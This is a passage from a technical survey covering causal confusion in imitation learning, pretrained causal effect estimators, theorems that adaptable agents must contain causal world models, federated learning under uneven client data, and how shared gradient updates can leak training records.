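Adding the car's recent path improved the model's predictions on held-out recordings but made its driving worse. The path shows what the driver was just doing, which helps predict the next action because people usually keep doing the same thing. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move on the screen. The model then predicted the player's moves in held-out games more accurately but scored fewer points when it played.

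Held-out recordings cannot expose this mistake, because the expert was in control when they were made. De Haan and colleagues therefore let the model act. They trained one network that could use any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used the total score from each run to work out which inputs to keep. On two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. Asking an expert what to do in selected situations also helped on those tasks, but not on the video games. The method requires the causes and the distractions to be in separate inputs, and the researchers tested it only on fairly simple tasks to which they had added a distraction themselves.

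Later work made the problem easier by assuming more or by building the search into training. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so it needs no trial runs. Robots can make other mistakes. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, and may use the bowl to find the cup. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot model that learns which parts of an image matter while it learns the task. It outperformed a standard version, but it represents each image as 153,600 numbers, far too many to test every subset.

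### Pretrained models that estimate effects

Estimating an effect has usually meant choosing a method and fitting new models for each dataset. Since 2025, researchers have done much of this work in advance by training neural networks that Stith and colleagues call causal foundation models. To create each training example, a program generates a random causal model and uses it to produce a table of records, with one treatment and one outcome per case. Because the program has the whole causal model, it can also simulate the intervention and calculate the true effect. From a very large number of these examples, the network learns to predict the effect using only the table. It can then estimate the effect from a new table of real records without further training.

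The first three such models differ in what they predict and in the data they trained on. CausalPFN (20 million parameters) predicts the average outcome under each treatment for patients with given characteristics. All its training examples satisfied ignorability and overlap. Do-PFN (7.3 million parameters) predicts the whole range of outcomes under an intervention. Some of its training examples had hidden confounders, so it could learn to report more uncertainty when the data don't determine the effect. CausalFM (2.7 million parameters) predicts the difference in outcomes between treatments. It has separate versions for different sets of assumptions, including a version that uses an instrument.

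Stith and colleagues compared them with established methods on two datasets, of 16,177 and 2,675 people, from research on a job-training programme. The characteristics and treatments were real, but the outcomes were simulated so that the true effects were known. The table shows the error in the average effect as a share of its true size. The T-learner, a standard method, fits one outcome model to treated people and another to untreated people.

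| | Error, larger dataset | Error, smaller dataset | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 1,803 seconds |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not given |

CausalPFN was competitive and nearly matched the T-learner at estimating effects for individuals. The other two predicted effects far too close to zero. Inverse-probability weighting, the simplest method in the table, had the best average rank for estimating the average effect. The difference in speed is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers gave the older methods 900 seconds to tune each component model, and the T-learner has two.

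A more cautious way to use pretraining is to keep the doubly robust formula and use a pretrained network only to produce μ̂ and p̂. Weckstein and colleagues tried this with TabPFN and Mitra, two networks pretrained for ordinary prediction on tables. In their harder simulation, the models were given only distorted versions of the four confounders. With 1,200 records, the average error was 6.0% of the true effect for TabPFN and 3.2% for Mitra, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93% and 94% of the time. The best conventional method, a combination of ten models, had an error of 12.2%, and its intervals contained the true effect only 69% of the time. Simple regression had an error of 30.2%, and its intervals contained the true effect 5% of the time.

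Those results used cross-fitting, in which the prediction for each record comes from a model fitted without that record. Without cross-fitting, TabPFN could memorise who had received the treatment, and with 200 records in the easier simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 66% of the time. In a second set of simulations, based on real data about 4,802 mothers and children, TabPFN with cross-fitting had the lowest error in all 35 settings where the researchers estimated the average effect.

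In all of these tests, the researchers designed the data so that the recorded variables were enough to remove the confounding. A pretrained network cannot determine from the kidney-stone table whether the best surgeons did more of the open operations. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge to the truth as the data grow if and only if the effect is identifiable under the assumptions built into its training examples. They also report studies that found errors even when the assumptions hold. Some of the models are biased, possibly because they were trained on too many examples with little confounding, and their estimates can also be wrong if the table includes a variable that the treatment affects. Some newer networks return bounds instead of a single estimate, including one that carries out a sensitivity analysis, but the user still has to decide how strong a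 hidden confounder could be.

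## Must an agent that adapts to shifts have a causal model?

Estimating the effect of a decision from past records requires causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt proved that, under strong conditions, an agent also needs causal knowledge to adapt well to new situations. This is less obvious, because many neural networks cope with new situations although nobody gave them a causal graph. The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the choices of an agent that adapts well enough.

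### The setting and the three theorems

The environment is a set of variables linked by a causal graph. The agent may see some of them, and it makes one decision. A utility U, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables, scores the result. The agent's regret is the average utility that its policy π loses compared with the best possible policy π*:

δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

Shifts are interventions on the environment. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting every patient's temperature to 37°C or raising it by one degree. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability q and a different one with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise in the new environment. An agent that also had to detect the shift would face a harder task,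 so it would need to know at least as much.

The three theorems are:

- If the agent's decisions are optimal after every mixture of local interventions, they determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility.
- If its regret is at most δ after every mixture, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may lack arrows for weak effects.
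- Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy after any such shift, and a model with small errors gives a policy with small regret.

The third theorem was largely known already. The first two are new because they assume nothing about how the agent works, whereas the theory of transport assumes that the agent's knowledge takes the form of a causal graph.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

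In the proof, an observer describes a shift, sees what the agent decides, and repeats this many times. The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, but none of the probabilities.

Suppose every patient on a ward has either a bacterial or a viral infection, and the agent must give them all the same diagnosis. It scores one point for each patient it diagnoses correctly. The infection is bacterial in 70% of unvaccinated patients and 10% of vaccinated ones. The story is invented, but the percentages come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

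The observer first describes a ward where nobody has had the vaccine, and the agent answers "bacterial". For a ward where everyone has the viral infection, it answers "viral". The observer then describes mixed wards, with a share q of patients from the first ward and the rest from the second. The bacterial share is 0.7q, so the best answer flips when 0.7q passes one half, at q = 5/7. The observer sees only the flip but can use it to calculate the first ward's bacterial share, 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

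The general formula is

q_crit = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ′)

where Δ is the difference in expected utility between the two decisions under the shift of interest, and Δ′ is the same difference under the comparison shift. The utility function gives Δ′, here −1. The flip gives q_crit, and solving for Δ gives 0.4, the difference between 70% and 30%.

When a fully vaccinated ward is mixed with an all-bacterial one, the flip comes at q = 5/9, which implies that 90% of vaccinated patients have the viral infection. Since imposing vaccination changes the infection rate, the graph needs an arrow from vaccination to infection. With more variables, the observer starts from those that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes, holding the other variables fixed to see which ones matter.

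An agent with some regret may flip too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.1 points per patient, it may flip anywhere between 64% and 79%, and the observer's estimate of the bacterial rate may be anywhere from 64% to 78%. With a limit of 0.01 points, the estimate lies between 69.3% and 70.7%.

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of this procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. Even when that limit was 30% of the pre-shift difference in utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers calculated the agent's policy from the true environment, so the simulation tests the procedure, not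 whether a trained system would adapt this well.

### What the assumptions exclude

The agent's decision must not change the environment in a way that affects the utility. Diagnosis and prediction usually meet this condition. Choosing a treatment does not meet it if the treatment affects survival by changing the patient's condition. The best decision must also depend on the environment. If one drug cured both infections, an agent could always prescribe it without knowing anything about vaccination.

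The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable that influences the utility, including variables it cannot see. This is a very large set of shifts, and handling a smaller set requires less knowledge. Suppose the infection agent only has to handle changes in the vaccination rate. The best answer is "bacterial" whenever more than two thirds of patients are unvaccinated. An agent that believed the two infection rates were 60% and 30%, instead of 70% and 10%, would switch answers at the same point, so its mistake would never make its decisions worse. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

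The limit on regret applies to each of these shifts separately, so the guarantee no longer holds if the agent fails badly under even one intervention, including one that would never happen in practice. The datasets on which ordinary training matched causal methods contain only a few naturally occurring shifts, so those results do not contradict the theorem.

Like the worst-case theorem for causal predictors, these results do not cover changes in how records were selected. They also do not cover the appearance of a new variable or a negligible set of finely tuned environments. In one such environment, a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's average, so the agent has no reason to learn about that variable.

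### When actions change the environment

Most agents do affect their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that such agents must also have learned a causal model if they can adapt to shifts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using the sprinkler.

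In the workshop version of their work, the observer needs an agent whose policy is optimal after every shift, and must already know which variables the decision directly affects and how they respond. For the sprinkler, the observer must know how watering and rain wet the grass before learning how the month affects the rain. One adaptable agent can then be enough for the observer to recover the model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

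The calculation quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. One term in its running time is proportional to n³b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values a variable can take. For 20 yes-or-no variables, b²ⁿ alone is about a trillion. In AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that no scalable version exists yet.

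### Many goals in one environment

An agent can also be flexible by pursuing many goals in an unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for this case. The environment has finitely many states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent always sees the current state. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

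To find P, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. One is to try the action many times and have it lead to the chosen state at most k times, and the other is to have this happen more than k times. If P is 0.7 and there are 100 attempts, a good agent will bet on "more than k" when k is well below 70 and on "at most k" when it is well above. The point where it switches gives an estimate of P with an error of at most

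√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the limit is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead.

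Tests of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to shifts. Suppose a patient's state consists of severity and lactate, measured together every hour. To plan with its usual actions, an agent only has to know how likely each combination is an hour later. It does not need to know whether severity affects lactate or the reverse, though that would matter if someone intervened on lactate directly.

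### Average regret and partial observation

No realistic agent is reliably good at every goal, so Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limits the agent's average regret over a set of either-or goals and lets the agent choose at random. Regret is the gap between the agent's success rate and the best possible rate, as a share of the best possible rate.

Suppose the right choice succeeds with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the wrong choice with probability w, its regret is 4mw/(1 + 2m). Low regret therefore forces the agent to choose correctly most of the time when m is large. When m is close to zero the bet is nearly a coin flip, and mistakes cost little. To separate the two cases, Nayebi uses a cut-off γ between 0 and ½. If each goal involves n attempts and the average regret is δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities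 is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

with t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)] and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For γ = 1/4, t is 1.73 and c is 2/3. With n = 100 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20, plus a term of order 1/100. This is too loose to be very useful in an environment with 20 states. The probabilities of moving to each state average 0.05 there, so guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of only 0.05. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.002, the bound falls to about 0.02.

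If the agent sees only part of the state, the observer can ask it to bet on future observations instead. Low average regret again means that the agent usually picks the likelier side when one side is clearly likelier. But those bets don't reveal how likely an event is, because the agent should bet the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi solves this by making the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying the lottery's odds to see where the agent switches.

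Low regret also requires memory. Two patients may have the same blood pressure today, although one has been stable for a week and the other's has been falling. If their histories call for opposite and confident predictions, an agent that treats them alike must get at least one prediction wrong. But an agent need not remember differences that never affect its bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends the many-goals theorem to random policies and partial observation, gives an extreme example: if all states look the same, an optimal agent may not need to know how one state leads to another.

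### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Under Nayebi's assumptions, choosing an action counts as an intervention, so the recovered model gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action a. A counterfactual question is about a single case under two actions, such as whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have survived without it.

If half of all patients die with the drug and half die without it, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. A patient who died after taking the drug would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. Giving or withholding the drug leads to the same death rate in both cases, so an agent can have zero regret without knowing which is true. Even a perfect model of interventions generally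 can't answer such counterfactual questions, unless the state and the action fully determine what happens next.

### Whether the agent really has the model

An observer may be able to calculate a causal model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not store one. A table listing the right diagnosis for every mix of patients would get a perfect score on the infection wards. The observer could still work out the 70% rate from the table, although that number appears nowhere in it. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

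Examining a network's internals can give more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers changed its internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike those in its training data.

The theorems also do not show how to train an adaptable agent. Training across many environments rewards causal knowledge, but the data may not contain enough information to acquire it. For example, records of two variables from one hospital generally cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions. An agent needs to know this to respond correctly to shifts in both variables, so no training method can guarantee good performance from those records alone. The theorems imply that a system will do badly under some shift in the set if it has not learned the causal structure,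 but that shift may never occur.

### Causal reasoning in current language models

Tests suggest that language models do not yet reason reliably about unfamiliar causes. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models as agents in survival games with hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error. The best possible strategy survives about 82% of the time, and all the leading models did significantly worse. Giving models more computation for reasoning did not reliably help. In one family of games, failed runs averaged 0.05 on one measure of causal reasoning, while the most successful runs averaged 0.42. In the other family, only about 0.3% of runs reached the top level, and those runs scored zero for causal reasoning.

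Those few successes apparently came from trial and error. They are consistent with the theorems, because doing well in one game is much easier than adapting to every change in its rules.

Models also have trouble with causal questions about a text. *METER* (2026) excluded questions that models could answer without reading the passage. On the rest, irrelevant details often misled models asked to identify causes, and their answers to higher-level questions often departed from the passage. Memorised knowledge can hide such weaknesses. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes earlier research in which models could recall known causal relations but failed to infer new ones from statistical evidence. Such a model might give good advice about smoking but misread records from an unfamiliar hospital.

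This evidence is indirect, because a model can explain causes badly and still act well, or the reverse. A direct test of the theorems' premise would measure the model's regret across many interventions.

### Planning when the shift is unknown

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the theorems on shifts and many goals treat an agent as a function from a known task or environment to a policy. In practice, an agent often has to work out for itself what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the agent a causal model for this purpose. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly while seeing only part of the state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, together called its belief, and updates this belief after every observation.

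In the causal version, the belief covers combinations of a state s and a shift σ. After action a and observation o, the update is

b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o) Σ_s b(s, σ) T(s′ | s, a; σ)

Here O is 1 if the new state s′ fits the observation and 0 otherwise. T is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the shift, with one factor for each variable, as in the hospital graph.

Suppose a delivery rover slips on 10% of its moves on normal ground and 40% on ice, and initially assigns equal probability to each surface. After one slip, its estimated probability of ice rises to 80%, and after a second slip in a row, to 94%. The rover can then slow down without relearning how its cameras or motors work.

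Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that, over a limited number of future steps, the best expected reward is still a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Standard planning algorithms rely on this property, so they still apply. But the problem gets larger, since 1,000 states and 50 possible shifts make 50,000 combinations. The rover also needs a correct causal model and a set of possible shifts before it starts, and the paper reports no experiments.

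## Federated training and the effect of uneven client data

Training on data from many hospitals can help a model cope with shifts in the data, but the standard federated learning method averages the models trained at each hospital, which can work poorly when the hospitals' data differ.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. It has the same goal as ordinary training on pooled records. Let client k hold nₖ of the n records, and let Fₖ(w) be the average error on those records of a model with parameters w. The method tries to

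minimise F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen client divides its records into batches. For each batch it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; batch), where η is the step size.
3. After one or more passes through its records, the client returns its new parameters, wₖ.
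4. The server averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records, and the result becomes the shared model.

If every client takes a single step using all its records, averaging the results gives exactly one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Taking more local steps reduces communication, which is slow and expensive for phones. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits spread evenly over 100 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. The model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each participating client took one local step per round, but only 18 when each made 20 passes over its data in small batches.

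The saving was smaller when most clients had examples of only two digits. Twenty passes cut the number of rounds from 483 to 173, and some intermediate settings were slower than taking one step. But when each client was a speaking role in Shakespeare's plays, local training cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a larger saving than on a shuffled version of the same text. The researchers suggest that this was because a few roles have many lines to learn from.

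Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate samples of digits and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed better than either original if both had started from the same random parameters, but poorly if they had started from different ones. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the shared model.

### Client drift

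Suppose two clients with the same number of records train a model with one parameter, θ. The first client's loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the second's is 9(θ − 10)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 10. The average loss is lowest at θ = 9, where it is 22.5.

If both clients train until they reach their own best values, 0 and 10, the server averages these to 5, where the average loss is 62.5. Further rounds do not help, because the clients return to 0 and 10 every time. With fewer local steps, the result lies between 5 and 9. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

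| Local steps per round | θ settles at | Average loss | Distance to that value left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 22.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 8.39 | 23.4 | 41% |
| 5 | 7.09 | 31.6 | 30% |
| 20 | 5.32 | 56.3 | 6% |
| Until fully trained | 5 | 62.5 | 0% |

With more local training, the model reaches its final value in fewer rounds, but that value is worse. The second client's loss rises nine times as steeply as the first's, so the second client should have more influence on the result. A single local step gives it more influence, because a steeper loss produces a larger step. Once both clients have finished training, the server receives only their final values, which don't show how steep each loss was.

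In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this movement towards each client's own optimum "client drift". They prove that it can slow federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data for every step.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to reduce the effect of uneven client data is to have clients take fewer or smaller local steps, but training then needs more rounds of communication. McMahan and colleagues suggest reducing local work only in the later stages of training.

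FedProx, a method from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, instead pulls each client towards the shared model. The client minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_shared‖²

where μ sets the strength of the pull. In the two-client example with full local training, θ settles at 6.43 for μ = 1 and at 8.39 for μ = 10. But with μ = 10, each round closes only 28% of the remaining distance. The pull reduces the error from drift at the price of slower training.

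SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step:

w ← w − η(gₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

Here gₖ is the client's gradient (the slope of its loss), cₖ is a running estimate of that gradient, and c is the average of these estimates over all clients. At θ = 9, the gradients are 9 for the first client and −9 for the second. If the estimates are accurate, subtracting cₖ cancels each client's gradient and adding c changes nothing, because the average is zero, so both clients stay at 9. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum.

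However, each client must store its estimate between rounds and send the server a second list of numbers, one for each model parameter. This is practical for a hospital that takes part in every round, but less so for a phone that takes part once.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten characters, using 100 clients and a simple linear classifier. In one version, they sorted the data by character before dividing it, so clients had very different records. In the other, they distributed a random 10% of the data evenly before sorting and dividing the rest. The table shows how many rounds each method took to reach 50% accuracy.

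| | Sorted, 1 local pass | Sorted, 20 passes | 10% shuffled, 1 pass | 10% shuffled, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 258 | over 1,000 | 74 | 18 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 979 | 916 |
| SCAFFOLD | 77 | 266 | 62 | 11 |

Training with one step per round took 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the partly shuffled data. Long local training therefore hurt in the first case and helped a lot in the second, even though 90% of the partly shuffled data was still sorted. FedProx might have done better with tuning, since μ stayed at 1 throughout.

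Alternatively, each client can train the shared model further on its own records and keep the result as a personal model. In the two-client example, this gives both clients a loss of zero, but the first client's model would have a loss of 450 on the second client's data. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) measured the same trade-off for models that recognise human activities. The shared model scored 0.81 on all clients' data, 0.08 less than a centrally trained model. Personal models scored above 0.8 on their own client's data but 0.55 to 0.7 on all clients' data. For a hospital, a personal model fits current patients better but offers less protection if the patient population changes.

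### Training large models across data centres

Local training with occasional averaging can also train large language models on computers that are far apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces one such method, DiLoCo, back to federated learning. Each group of computers, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its changes. The system averages these changes and uses the result as a gradient for a second optimiser, whose momentum also takes earlier rounds into account. According to the paper, the method reduces communication but makes aggregation less effective.

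In the largest experiments described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, models did about as well on standard tests as those trained the ordinary way. They had up to 9 billion parameters, which is modest for a language model in 2026. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

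The main advantage was that a failure stopped only one learner. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The finished models were about equally good.

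Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on chips of different speeds. When the system waited for all eight learners before each update, it did useful work only 84% of the time. Updating as soon as one learner was ready raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait, timed to fit into gaps that would occur anyway, kept the system fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0.

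These results are good evidence that averaging works at scale when every learner gets a similar mix of data, which one company can arrange but a group of hospitals cannot.

### Average accuracy and the worst-served client

Joining a federation does not always improve a client's accuracy. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) found that each hospital's own model was best for its own patients but failed at other hospitals. A model trained centrally on all the hospitals' data also did worse on a hospital's patients than that hospital's own model, so averaging the hospitals' models was not the only cause of the lower performance. A federated method that balanced the hospitals' contributions performed nearly as well as the central model across all hospitals.

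In another medical test, *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), federation raised the average AUROC at member sites from 0.594 to 0.606 with five sites and from 0.542 to 0.615 with 25. Sites with little data of their own gained from taking part. But on unseen data the federated models scored only 0.543 with five sites and 0.549 with 25, while models trained centrally on pooled records scored 0.663 and 0.651.

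An average can also conceal a client that the model serves badly. At the best shared value in the two-client example, the losses are 40.5 and 4.5. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proposed minimising the largest error over all possible mixtures of the clients:

minimise over w: max_λ Σₖ λₖ Fₖ(w)

The weights λₖ are at least zero and add up to 1, so the maximum is the loss of the worst-served client. In the example, this gives θ = 7.5, where both clients have a loss of 28.1. The first client's loss falls, but the second's rises, and the average loss rises from 22.5 to 28.1.

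This is a worst-case guarantee like the one for causal predictors, but for a much smaller set of shifts. It covers any change in the proportions of the clients' data, but not a new relation between the variables.

Mohri and colleagues tested the idea on census records, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000. Only 413 of the 32,561 training records were for people with doctorates. Accuracy for that group rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. In a second test, classifying three kinds of clothing, accuracy improved both for the worst-served class and on average. These tests had only two or three groups, and the researchers warn that treating each client as a separate group may generalise poorly when there are very many clients. They suggest grouping similar clients first.

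In later tests with more clients, reported in *FedPCD* (2026), only 5% of clients took part in each round of training on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Although agnostic federated learning minimises the worst-case error during training, the worst-served client in five runs had an accuracy of 0% with the finished model, compared with 41% with the paper's own method.

Measures of fairness can also mislead. *FedPCD* notes that methods with an accuracy near 10%, no better than guessing, had little spread in accuracy between clients. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that its method raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients by 221.5% relative to the next best method on CIFAR-10. In *FedPCD*'s tests, CRAFT was among the most accurate of the older methods but also one of the two with the widest spread.

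Testing each client only on its own data can be misleading. If a client has records of only one class, a model that always predicts that class will get a perfect score. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) avoids this by scoring each client's classes on a test set that contains every class, which penalises a model for predicting those classes too often. It also reports the tenth percentile of client scores, because the minimum of ten scores is noisy.

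Uneven client data remains a problem when training starts from a large pretrained model. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) studied clients that together adapt a pretrained image model by training a small set of added inputs. On photographs of plants and animals, five of seven existing methods had 0% accuracy at the fifth percentile of clients. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports that pretrained models can widen the gap between the average and the worst-served client when the clients' labels are extremely uneven. That experiment used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

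### Slow and missing clients

Federated averaging often discards clients that do not finish their local training in time. Li, Sahu and colleagues simulated this with 0%, 50% and 90% of the chosen clients running late. On uneven data, using the late clients' unfinished work made training faster and more stable than discarding it. Adding the pull towards the shared model helped further. With both changes, accuracy in the most uneven settings was an average of 22 percentage points higher than with federated averaging. On evenly distributed data, discarding late clients did little harm, because the remaining clients had similar records.

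Clients that miss rounds can also change what the model learns. Suppose the second client in the two-client example misses a third of the rounds, and the server averages whatever it receives. With small steps, θ then settles near 8.2 instead of 9, and the second client's loss rises from 4.5 to 14.9.

People with different data often take part at different rates. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times. Mohri and colleagues imagine a federation made up mainly of expensive phones, where 70% of the owners of expensive phones are technical users, compared with only 5% of the owners of ordinary phones. The resulting model would suit technical users but be a poor fit for most of the people who will use it.

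The server can give more weight to kinds of clients that seldom take part, but not to kinds that never do. The same limit applies to estimating a treatment's effect on kinds of patients who never received it. It also applies to agnostic federated learning, whose guarantee covers only mixtures of the clients that supplied data. The guarantee would not cover a hospital whose old computers always miss the deadline.

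### Clients that never took part

A federated model may be used on new records from clients that helped train it or on records from clients that did not. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, call the performance difference between the two the participation gap. They measured it by excluding some clients from training, along with some of the remaining clients' records. The table gives accuracy on four of their six tasks.

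| | Federated, members | Federated, new clients | Central, members | Central, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 86.3% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 57.2% | 54.2% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| Next word, Stack Overflow | 25.5% | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

Central training had similar gaps, so differences between clients caused them rather than the averaging. The gaps were small on average, but very low scores tended to be more common among new clients.

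Many benchmarks would miss this problem. Researchers often create uneven clients by giving each a different mixture of labels, but Yuan and colleagues found almost no participation gap in such data. They found a clear gap when each client held one real person's handwriting. Theoretical work often misses the problem too. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that most studies analyse only new records from participating clients.

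Federated methods that perform well across participating sites may often perform well at new sites too. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) found this tendency when it compared methods for outlining structures in medical images and tested them on five datasets from outside the federation. The pattern resembles accuracy on the line and, like it, may not hold if a correlation shared by all the participating sites is reversed at the new site.

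The best evidence that training on data from more people makes models more robust comes from an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that kept the total amount of data fixed. They trained on 128 handwritten digits from each of 5% of the writers, on 8 from each of 80%, and on combinations in between. Spreading the same number of digits over more writers improved accuracy both for writers whose data was used in training and for new ones. Adding a hospital with an unfamiliar kind of patient may therefore improve a model more than adding the same number of records from hospitals already taking part.

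That benefit depends on new clients resembling the wider population from which the members came. Even then, the shared model may not suit every member. In the earlier drug example, the association between treatment and death reversed between two hospitals. If the hospitals had the same number of patients and no record of severity, a shared model would learn death rates of about 21% with the drug and 20.5% without it, which are wrong for both hospitals and hide the drug's benefit. Correcting client drift would only bring the model closer to these figures, because they are the correct rates for the combined data, which federated averaging is meant to fit.

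## What shared updates reveal, and how they are protected

Hospitals that train a model together exchange model updates instead of patient records. But each hospital calculates its update from its records, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards from the update to the records. Keeping records at the hospital therefore does not guarantee their privacy. Some protections limit who can see an update, while others add noise so that the result reveals little about any one person.

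### Reading a record from an update

Suppose a hospital takes a single training step on one patient, aged 72 with a lactate of 4.1. In the first layer of a neural network, each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant, called its bias. Let g be the neuron's error signal, which measures how much the error would change if the neuron's output changed slightly. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, explain that if the neuron is active and x is the input, then

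gradient for the weights = g × x

gradient for the bias = g

If g is 0.2, the gradients for the two weights are 14.4 and 0.82, and the gradient for the bias is 0.2. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives 72 and 4.1, the values in the patient's record.

Larger batches make this harder. When the hospital averages the gradients of several patients, the division gives a mixture of their records, weighted by their error signals. Suppose the first patient's signal is 0.3 and the batch also contains a 40-year-old with a lactate of 1.1 and a signal of 0.1. The division then gives an age of 64 and a lactate of 3.35, which match neither patient. But if the neuron is active for only one patient in the batch, the division still recovers that patient's record exactly.

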